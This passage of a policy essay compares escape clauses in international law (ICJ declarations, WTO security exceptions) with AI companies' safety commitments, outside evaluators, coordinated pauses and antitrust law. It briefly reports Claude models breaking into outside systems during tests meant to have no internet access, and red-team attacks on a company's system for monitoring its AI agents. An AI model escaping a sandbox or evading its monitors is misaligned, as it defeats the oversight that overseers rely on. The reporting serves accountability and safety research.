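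Generous exceptions did not stop the strongest states from leaving either. France had excluded disputes about national defence, and the United States could exclude any dispute by calling it domestic, yet both left after cases that angered them. Between 1990 and 2019, when most new declarations allowed some escape, 26 states joined for the first time and only three left.

### Other reasons for the decline

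Between 1955 and 1979, the number of states that could file a declaration rose by 75, mostly through decolonisation, while the number of declarations rose by only 12. Many of the new states were wary of giving up sovereignty they had just won. The court gave them a reason to distrust it in 1966, when it ruled, after nearly six years of proceedings, that Ethiopia and Liberia had no standing to challenge South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. Several African states had filed declarations soon after independence, but only Botswana and Togo did so between 1970 and 1984. The number began to recover after Nicaragua's case against the United States showed that a small country could win against a superpower in the court.

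The court also became more useful to the states that sue, which matters to a government deciding whether to file a declaration. In the four decades before Nicaragua's case, states brought 32 cases without the other side's fresh consent and won at least partly on the substance in eight. They did so in 17 of the 28 such cases begun since 2000 and no longer awaiting judgment.

None of this has much to do with exceptions, and the timing suggests they weren't the main cause. The share of states with declarations fell while Britain, France, India and Pakistan were giving up their self-judging clauses, and it rose while the right to withdraw immediately was becoming standard.

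Most states have accepted the court for disputes under at least some treaties, and where a major treaty lets parties opt out, on average only about a fifth do. A plaintiff can therefore often sue a state that has no declaration. This helps to explain why fewer cases now use the optional clause, but not why most states stay out of it. Treaties also show why it helps if a state loses something by leaving. The United States left the optional clause in 1985, but for decades afterwards other states sued it under treaties it had signed between 1955 and 1963. It has since left all three of those treaties. Two of them were separate protocols about disputes, which a state can leave while keeping the main treaty.

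Exceptions thus probably did not drive many states away. They did weaken the promises of the states that stayed, but a count of declarations can't show this because it treats Britain's the same as Denmark's. The damage is also hard to measure from court cases. States that invoked the optional clause established jurisdiction 45 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 39 per cent for states that relied on treaties about particular subjects. But a government usually does not sue if it sees that an exclusion would block its case, and nobody records the cases that are never brought.

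### When an escape clause helps

Economists and political scientists have a more favourable theory of exceptions, developed mostly for trade. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that both gain from low tariffs. In each period, each government learns how hard its own industries are pressing for protection, but it cannot foresee the pressure in later periods. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement and may end it. An escape clause lets that government raise its tariffs temporarily, pay a penalty and return to the agreement. The other country does not retaliate because it may need the clause itself later.

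Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose escaping a safety agreement is normally worth 1 point a month to Alder, one of the two invented AI companies, but an emergency makes it worth 6 in one month out of ten.

- If escaping is free, Alder escapes every month and the agreement does nothing.
- If it costs 3 points, Alder escapes only in emergencies, and its rival Birch can count on it nine months out of ten.
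- If it costs 8 points, Alder never uses the clause. In an emergency it has to endure the loss or leave the agreement altogether.

Any deduction between 1 and 6 points for using the exception separates the emergencies from the ordinary months. Nobody has to decide whether an emergency was real, because Alder wouldn't give up 3 points to gain 1 in an ordinary month. An exception that the promisor judges for itself can therefore work, provided that the promisor has to give up a suitable amount to use it. This is useful where outsiders cannot see the reasons for an escape. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) includes this problem in its model of trade agreements.

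Others must be able to see when someone uses the escape clause, however. If they notice only one use in four, a penalty of 3 points is too small to stop Alder even in ordinary months. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the international institution checks whether a country that used the clause has accepted the penalty, but does not force it to.

The theory also predicts when negotiators will want exceptions. Rosendorff and Milner tested two conjectures from Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, that agreements become more flexible when the future is more uncertain and when the parties disagree more about how to divide the gains. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. A right to withdraw has a similar defence, since a government or company may sign an ambitious agreement only if it knows it can leave if the agreement turns out badly.

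The trade rules also show how an exception with few conditions can replace a more demanding one. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. It could avoid compensation by accusing the exporters of selling at unfairly low prices, and some economists regard such complaints as a poor man's escape clause. OpenAI has a similar choice between its adjustment clause, which it must invoke publicly, and its allowance for baseline risk, which it need not announce.

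The main consequence of withdrawing under the optional clause is embarrassment, which is sometimes enough to deter a government. Vermeer and Akande report that Australia knew Nauru and Portugal were about to sue it and chose not to change its declaration. But Australia, Britain and Canada changed theirs on other occasions, so embarrassment is evidently not enough when a government cares enough about the dispute.

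### What carries over to AI companies

A state that stays out of the optional clause does not weaken the promises of the others. Denmark and Poland can sue each other whatever China does. But a developer that stays out of a slowdown can overtake everyone who joined. The court has functioned with more than 60 per cent of states outside the clause, while a slowdown might fail if one leading company stayed out. An exception that persuades the last holdout to sign is therefore worth more among AI companies than among states. It also does more harm if the holdout uses it, because the others will have slowed down in the meantime. The small number of companies is an advantage, because five or six developers could negotiate a single text with a closed list of exceptions, as governments did for the law of the sea, instead of each writing its own declaration as the 75 states did.

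AI development is also much faster than litigation between states. The court took two years to dismiss France's case against Norway, and the usual notice period of six months is longer than the lead any American AI company has over its closest rival. At any speed, a promisor can escape if its notice period is shorter than the warning it gets, but the notice periods states use don't show how long a company's should be.

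Speed causes a deeper problem for the defence of flexibility. In the trade model, a country accepts a penalty for using the escape clause and later returns to the agreement, because governments expect to deal with one another for generations and want to protect their reputations. A developer that hopes for a decisive lead may not care about later rounds, so it would have to bear the penalty immediately or deposit it in advance. Rosendorff and Milner observe that some arms control agreements, such as the American-Soviet treaties on strategic weapons, contained no escape clause of the trade kind. A slowdown in AI may have more in common with those treaties than with a tariff agreement, because a company that has used the pause to pull ahead can't give back its lead as easily as a country can lower a tariff again the next year.

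Secrecy further weakens the defence of escape clauses. A state must send its declaration, and any change to it, to the UN Secretary-General, and other governments soon hear of it. Iceland filed on 26 February 2026, and the court announced it on 2 March. Anthropic need not announce that a duty to delay has started or stopped. If an AI company can use its exception without anyone noticing, using it has effectively no consequences for the company, whatever the text says, so the theory that supports escape clauses does not support secret ones.

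The profit motive matters mainly because it puts constant pressure on a company, while an escape clause suits occasional emergencies. If Alder's rivals are so close that escaping is worth 6 points in nine months out of ten, a penalty of 3 points no longer restrains it in most months, and a penalty above 6 removes the flexibility that the clause was supposed to provide. Competition also affects all the companies at once. Rosendorff and Milner say that shocks shared by both countries would not alter their central result, but two countries that raise tariffs together only lose some trade for a while. If all the leading developers dropped their safeguards in the same month, nobody would be keeping the agreement when the danger was greatest. However, companies are easier to penalize than states because they have investors, insurers and bank accounts, and a fine affects them more predictably than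 embarrassment affects a government.

Companies, unlike states, also have a government above them. A legislature can set and collect a penalty for using an escape clause, and it can bind a developer that refuses to sign. California has made a start, although its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small beside the cost of training a leading model. This advantage is limited to developers under the same government. An American developer and a Chinese one have no common government, so a promise between them has to rely on the same things as a promise between states. A government may also prefer that developers race, as Trump apparently does.

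Companies seem to share some habits with states. They copy one another. OpenAI published its clause on careless rivals six months after Anthropic had widened its own, though it may well have reached the idea independently, and four leading companies have now weakened their promises to pause unilaterally. Companies can also improve their reputations with a promise that binds them very little, as Britain can with its declaration. They have the same reason as states to prefer exceptions that don't disadvantage them. The court's reciprocity made self-judging clauses a disadvantage for governments that wanted to sue. A company faces a similar disadvantage only if its exception also frees its rivals and it cares whether they slow down.

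The last difference is that even the loosest reservation came before a court of about fifteen judges, and the United States gave up its claim against Bulgaria rather than ask them to narrow its own reservation. In a declaration, a state also promises only to answer for its conduct in court, so a state that escapes the court may still behave well. In a safety framework, a company makes a promise about the conduct itself, and if it wrongly escapes that promise, a judgment two years later cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. Requiring companies to pay when they use an exception could do part of a court's work, because it would make false emergencies unprofitable without a ruling on each one. But someone outside the company would still have to establish that it used the exception and make it pay, because a company that settles both questions for itself can decide that it owes nothing.

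## Who decides whether the condition is met

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, have agreed to limit their training runs, and either may leave "if it considers that the other has broken the limit". If Alder leaves, the agreement's value to Birch depends on what an outsider is allowed to ask about Alder's decision.

| Review | What the outsider asks | When Alder loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did Alder say that Birch had broken the limit? | Never |
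| Good faith | Did Alder honestly believe it, and leave for that reason? | If it was pretending |
| Reasonableness | Could a sensible company have believed it on Alder's evidence? | If the evidence was far too thin |
| Fresh decision | Did Birch break the limit? | If Birch kept to it, however careful Alder was |

In 1960, the United States claimed the first kind of treatment when it told the International Court of Justice that a determination under its own clause was final, however arbitrary. International judges have since applied the other three kinds, sometimes to clauses that look just as self-judging.

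### A French file and a missing explanation

Bernard Borrel, a French judge who advised Djibouti's justice ministry, died there in 1995. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for the file from its investigation into his death. A 1986 treaty obliged the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but let either refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The French investigating judge refused because the file contained declassified intelligence documents.

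When Djibouti sued France, the International Court of Justice held in June 2008 that the treaty gave France very wide discretion, but that France still had to use it in good faith. The court therefore checked whether the French judge had the authority to refuse and whether the treaty allowed her reason, and was satisfied on both points. It did not decide for itself whether sending the file would have harmed France. This was good-faith review, in which an outside body checks whether a self-judged decision was honest and reasoned but does not decide the matter afresh.

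The court did rule unanimously against France on a smaller point. The treaty required a state to give reasons for a refusal, and France's letter to Djibouti gave none. Djibouti learned the reason from France's filings in the lawsuit, and the court considered that too late.

Lauterpacht had feared that judges could not review good faith without examining the whole dispute and accusing a government of lying. The court avoided both, but its check was weak, because a government with a worse motive could have given the same reason and passed. The duty to give reasons was easier to enforce, because anyone could see that the letter contained none. Anthropic's Appendix A imposes no such duty.

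An internal reviewer could strengthen the check by comparing the company's reasons for leaving the commitment with its other statements. If Alder told investors in April that Birch was keeping to the limit, then left the commitment in May with no new evidence, Alder would have trouble showing that it was honest.

### Russia's transit ban

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations, one of which is a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2016 Russia required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to go through Belarus, and it banned the transit of some goods altogether. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia replied that the exception left everything to its own judgement, and the United States agreed that a WTO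 panel could not review Russia's use of it.

The panel rejected that view in April 2019, in the WTO's first ruling on the exception. It reviewed some parts of the clause more strictly than others. The panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it treated as a question of fact. Russia could largely define its own security interests if it did so in good faith. It could also judge which measures were necessary, but their link to the emergency had to be at least plausible. Russia won because it had been in conflict with Ukraine since 2014 and the restrictions concerned their shared border.

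Plausibility is a mild form of reasonableness review, but a government can fail it. After Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017, it kept the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and did not prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that showed beIN's programmes. A WTO panel decided in 2020 that keeping beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly protect Saudi security, because it limited contact with Qataris. The panel found no such connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ.

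The same test would suit some competitor clauses. If Alder switched off its filters against biological weapons because Birch had a better coding model, a reviewer could reject the excuse without measuring Birch's lead.

The best example of a court deciding the question afresh is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the merits of Nicaragua's case against the United States. A 1956 treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. The court noted that, unlike the trade agreement, the treaty did not include the word "considers". The judges therefore decided for themselves what was necessary, and found that mining Nicaragua's harbours was not. Anthropic's competitor clauses mostly use wording closer to "considers" ("as far as we can tell", "we no longer believe"), so even a court would probably review them only for good faith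 or plausibility.

### Washington refuses to be judged

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained, and in December 2022 WTO panels ruled for all four. The panels accepted that the world was producing too much steel but did not think this amounted to an emergency in international relations. Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese.

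The US government rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the metal tariffs because of them. It said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a country's security decisions. In January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the appeals because the United States had blocked appointments to it for years. A panel's ruling does not become binding while an appeal is pending, so the appeals kept the rulings from taking effect.

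France and Russia could still rely on their exceptions after an outsider had reviewed them, which suggests that an honest government loses little by accepting moderate review. The American cases show that review is limited when the losing party can disable the reviewing body. An AI company that can end its reviewer's access has a similar power, and can use it without filing an appeal.

### What a judge would have to know about a rival

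To apply a competitor clause, a judge needs to know up to three things about the rival: whether it is training a new model, what its models can do, and which safeguards it uses.

| Fact about the rival | What outsiders can check now | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New data centres and their power supply | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Capabilities | Any released model, by testing it | Unreleased models and the pace of progress |
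| Safeguards | Published descriptions, and filters that testers can attack | Whether the safeguards run everywhere, and how well staff monitor models inside the company |

The secret column matters more as companies use their best models internally. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2 that it did not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The public learned this in November because Anthropic had given METR internal access.

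Safeguards can also differ from their descriptions. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. Anthropic disclosed this in August. A rival that had promised to match Anthropic's protections during those eleven months would have matched protections that Anthropic described but did not fully apply.

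Sometimes a company does not know whether the condition is met. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, it came across a set it had missed, which contained a fourth. Preparing for the review thus exposed a problem before METR had received the transcripts. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

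### Outside reviewers of risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of heavily redacted risk reports on highly capable models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, including knowledge of how such tests can produce misleading results. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody who conducts or supervises the review can be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic.

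Anthropic's secrecy rules place fairly few limits on the reviewer. The company may cut material from the public version to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it may cut material from the reviewer's copy only if sharing it would be illegal or would endanger the company's legal rights. Reviewers must keep secrets such as a model's size or cost, but may otherwise publish what they like. Anthropic asks them to state whether the cuts were justified and whether the missing material affects any disagreement they have with the report. Readers may therefore learn that the public version omits something important without learning what it is.

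The reviewer comments only after Anthropic's executives have decided what to do about the models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision and approve the report, then send it to the board and the trust. The reviewer receives the report within a week of that and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. The reviewer also has access only to Anthropic. It could judge whether the company honestly or reasonably believed that a rival was close, but to decide whether the rival really was close, it would need similar access to the rival.

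In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment (their pursuit of unintended goals) posed a low risk of catastrophe. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

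Examples in the private version of the report made Jurkovic and colleagues think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they did not change their overall verdict. This matters for a competitor clause because a rival may have to match that monitoring, and a company that had read only the public report would have overestimated it.

The review was also limited. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described the result as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, which is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic, but a company with more to hide could have used the veto.

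METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it had to withhold more. It could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It also listed, as far as it could, which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic had a fair reason for the redactions, but readers had to trust METR's judgement on the most important question.

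Reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. METR criticised the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It later updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to publish in a new version of the report (METR, 2026).

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic has since begun doing so. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving employee-like access in October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

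EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace, and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, which is an improvement on the terms of the October review. It can still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether something belongs in a category. This is a narrow self-judging clause in an arrangement meant to check self-judgement, and METR could limit its effect by disclosing how often Anthropic used it.

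A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* lists this work in October, and a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March. Such a visit can reveal weaknesses in a safeguard, but somebody has to stay to check whether the company is still keeping a promise two months later.

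Both companies' promises were voluntary. Anthropic mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November Amodei proposed that Congress include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in a law on frontier AI.

### One auditor for several companies

Embedded evaluators can tell the world what one company is doing, but a reciprocal commitment depends on at least two. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, suggested that several developers could share an auditor. Their scheme has five steps:

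1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Experts analyse the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

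Public pressure, an agreement among the developers, or a law could hold them to their commitments. In one version, the developers hire a shared auditor to test their models and agree to pause if any model fails.

To serve Alder and Birch, the auditor would have to test for more than dangerous capabilities, but with access to both companies it could determine which was ahead and by how much. It could give them a monthly yes or no on whether both had kept to the limit, without passing on any technical details.

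Even a yes or no reveals something. If the auditor orders a pause because a model can design a new virus, every developer learns that such a model is possible, and some may guess whose it is. A monthly answer about a training limit gives away much less. (A shared auditor might also cause trouble under competition law.)

Something close to this has already happened on a small scale. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents inside their companies during the same month. The exercise was a pilot and did not oblige any company to pause. It did not include xAI or the Chinese developers, so the report could not have determined whether a condition that applied to every close competitor had been met.

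### Can the judge be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties as close as some of these would probably have to decline the audit.

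Anthropic's rule against family, romantic and household ties covers the clearest conflicts, but not friendships or shared lunches. METR's published record is better evidence of its independence. METR has said that one Anthropic report did not support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate, which a captured reviewer would not usually do. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could do little beyond complaining in public.

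Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators, when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of that to apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, he expects the money to come from Anthropic investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also points out that supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it.

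METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. That would cover roughly 177 salaries of $400,000 for a year if METR had no other costs, so an evaluator can compete for junior staff as long as donations continue at this level. It cannot match the eight- and nine-figure pay packages that Karpf says top engineers attract. A public levy on developers would be a steadier source of funding than donations, and a ban on joining a company soon after reviewing it would slow the movement of staff from evaluators to developers. Anthropic aimed to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes.

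Companies have the opposite worry, that an outsider who sees everything may leak it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) also reported two security incidents. In March, thieves stole a key to publicly available models, and in May, somebody probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nothing sensitive was obtained, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security. An auditor shared by five developers would be a more attractive target than any current evaluator, which is a good reason to let it keep as little information as possible and do most of its work on the companies' own computers.

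The shortage of qualified reviewers may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Anthropic writes in its policy that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Five companies with six evaluators each would need 30 people who understand frontier models and do not work for a developer. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She also says that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A clause that requires Alder to match Birch's safeguards therefore needs the same tests at both companies. Sharing one auditor would help with this and require fewer experts, but the auditor's mistakes would affect every company.

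### "Clear evidence" and the burden of proof

Even a good judge will often be unsure, and then the result depends on who had to prove what. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead begins only with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that no competitor will, and suppose that "clear" means at least 90 per cent. (Anthropic gives no figure.)

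- Under Anthropic's wording, it must delay if *p* is at least 0.9.
- If Anthropic instead had to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor would soon have such a model, it would be free only if *p* were 0.1 or less.

If *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9, the same evidence leads to opposite answers depending on who bears the burden of proof. Most real cases probably fall in that range because companies hide their unreleased models, so choosing who bears the burden decides those cases in advance.

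The burden of proof also affects how hard a company looks for evidence about its rivals. Under the present wording, Anthropic is free to proceed if it doesn't know how close its rivals are, so it gains nothing from finding out that they are far behind. If the burden were reversed, Anthropic would have to wait until it found evidence of a close competitor, so it would have a strong reason to look. The serious drawback is that a secretive rival could overtake a company while it waited. Few companies would accept that rule without a short time limit or an auditor inside the rival.

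Courts often take account of who can get the evidence. At the WTO, Russia had to justify its restrictions because it was relying on an exception. It described the emergency only vaguely, but the panel accepted this because the conflict with Ukraine was common knowledge. What a competitor is running in its data centre is not public, and the competitor has the proof. A commitment could therefore require each company to show that it is keeping to the limit, and treat any company that shuts out the auditor as having broken it. A company would then have to admit auditors if it wanted its rivals to keep to the limit.

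A company can fairly bear the burden of proof when the question is about its own models, because it has the evidence. Anthropic used to accept this. From October 2024, its policy required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Under its current policy, Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that it is.

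The difference between the two burdens of proof could have changed the outcome in July 2026, when METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. This finding triggered no obligation under the current burden, because Anthropic itself had not determined that the models had crossed. The older burden would have required Anthropic to show that the models were a safe distance from the threshold. It could hardly have shown this for models so close, and would have had to treat them as highly capable about four months before it declared the threshold met.

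## Competition law and what makes the promise binding

The records a shared auditor would use to prove to Alder that Birch had kept to their limit on training runs could also prove to a court that the two companies had agreed to that limit. Under American competition law, courts are very suspicious of agreements between rivals to produce less. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work, such as commitment, notice, verification and penalties, would also help prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

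### How a court would judge a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. A company that decides alone to slow down does not violate it, because it has made no agreement.

If a court finds an agreement, it usually applies the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But it condemns a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A court could well treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products that customers want.

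Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of its members' work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous in their profession.

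The AI companies' case for slowing down together is uncomfortably similar, since they also say that competition makes everyone cut corners. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with pauses triggered by tests and monitored by outsiders, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. The companies could also argue that joint testing gives customers a better product, a benefit the rule of reason does recognise. This might justify a few weeks of testing, but hardly a year without new models.

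Subscribers have already sued over the 2026 offers to slow down. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the essay, the other executives' same-day replies and the July employee statement. They do not object to a company slowing down alone. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

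This evidence looks weak. The replies named no limit or starting date, and American courts do not infer an agreement merely because rivals say or do similar things. If the executives had included those details, their promises would have been more useful, but they would also have strengthened the lawsuit.

Competition law thus gives companies a reason to draft their commitments loosely. A cautious lawyer would probably advise Alder to avoid stating a limit or naming a judge, and to decide for itself when its exceptions apply. Deciding for itself would help only a little, because an agreement that either side may leave is still an agreement until one does.

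A company that loses such a case pays three times the plaintiffs' losses. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a three-month joint pause makes a subscription worth $5 a month less to 20 million people. They lose $300 million, and the companies owe $900 million. A company could therefore risk far more by keeping a joint promise than by breaking its own, for which California's fine is up to $1 million.

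### Which designs are safest

Felstead assessed the versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme and found that legal risk rises with the degree of commitment. The table adds an exchange of public promises, which he did not grade, and a pause required by law.

| Design | Risk under Section 1 | What holds Birch to the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch each decide alone to pause | Low | Public pressure |
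| Each publicly promises to pause if the other does | Uncertain, because a court might read the promises as an offer and an acceptance | Public pressure, and the knowledge that Alder will resume |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Moderate | The auditor's tests and Birch's contract |
| Alder and Birch sign an agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se | Whatever checks and penalties they agree |
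| A law requires both to pause | Very low | The government |

The shared auditor is easier to defend than a signed agreement because Alder and Birch make no direct promises to each other. But if Alder's model fails a test, Birch has to stop work too, so the contracts together still limit what both companies produce. American courts have sometimes found an illegal agreement among competitors who dealt mainly through one intermediary. An auditor that only reported whether each company had kept its own published promise would presumably be legally safer than one that could order both to stop.

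OpenAI's charter promises that if another careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This promise could move from the first row of the table towards the fourth. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the other project would presumably have to agree to OpenAI's help. He doubts that OpenAI will ever have to keep the promise, because the charter does not define a careful project or say how close to success it must be. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which in practice OpenAI would estimate itself.

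Fear of competition law may already be limiting which of each other's models AI companies test. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have been worried about scrutiny from regulators. A competitor clause depends mostly on unreleased models, which those tests did not cover.

### Guidance, an exemption or a duty to pause

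The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, could say which joint safety measures they would accept. In 2000 they published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and in July 2026 they were still working on them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead would like the new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a specific plan.

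Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw some use in guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that the engineers' case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, in which case guidance could offer companies little. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the subscribers could have sued in September even if the department had approved the plan.

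Only Congress can grant an exemption from competition law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one so that they can slow down together. The administration and several others have criticized the request. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

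David Sacks rejected the idea of the government suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel". But *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told the companies the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Without an exemption, their lawyers would warn them against that kind of agreement.

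Smaller developers have their own reason to object. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, names Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, in connection with criticism that the leading companies' proposals would partly protect them from smaller rivals. An exemption would create this danger if it let the leaders write standards that only they could afford. Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues compared, so the company might have to spend the most to meet a common standard. The objection is weaker against a simple pause at the frontier, which would give Cohere time to catch up. An exemption could therefore cover limits on the largest training runs without letting the leaders set conditions for everyone else.

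Felstead's proposals are narrower than a general exemption. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and the companies can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, so they would owe $300 million in the example above instead of $900 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, through a public, temporary and reviewable process.

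Congress could also copy its 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Mills reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed something similar in July 2026 for AI companies that share information about threats. Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Sharing warnings would help companies know when a pause was needed, but they would still need permission to pause together.

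Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American companies would also no longer have to rely on one another's promises. But he considered such a law the least likely option in the near term. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still discussing what the agencies or Congress should do, and companies had no new guidelines.

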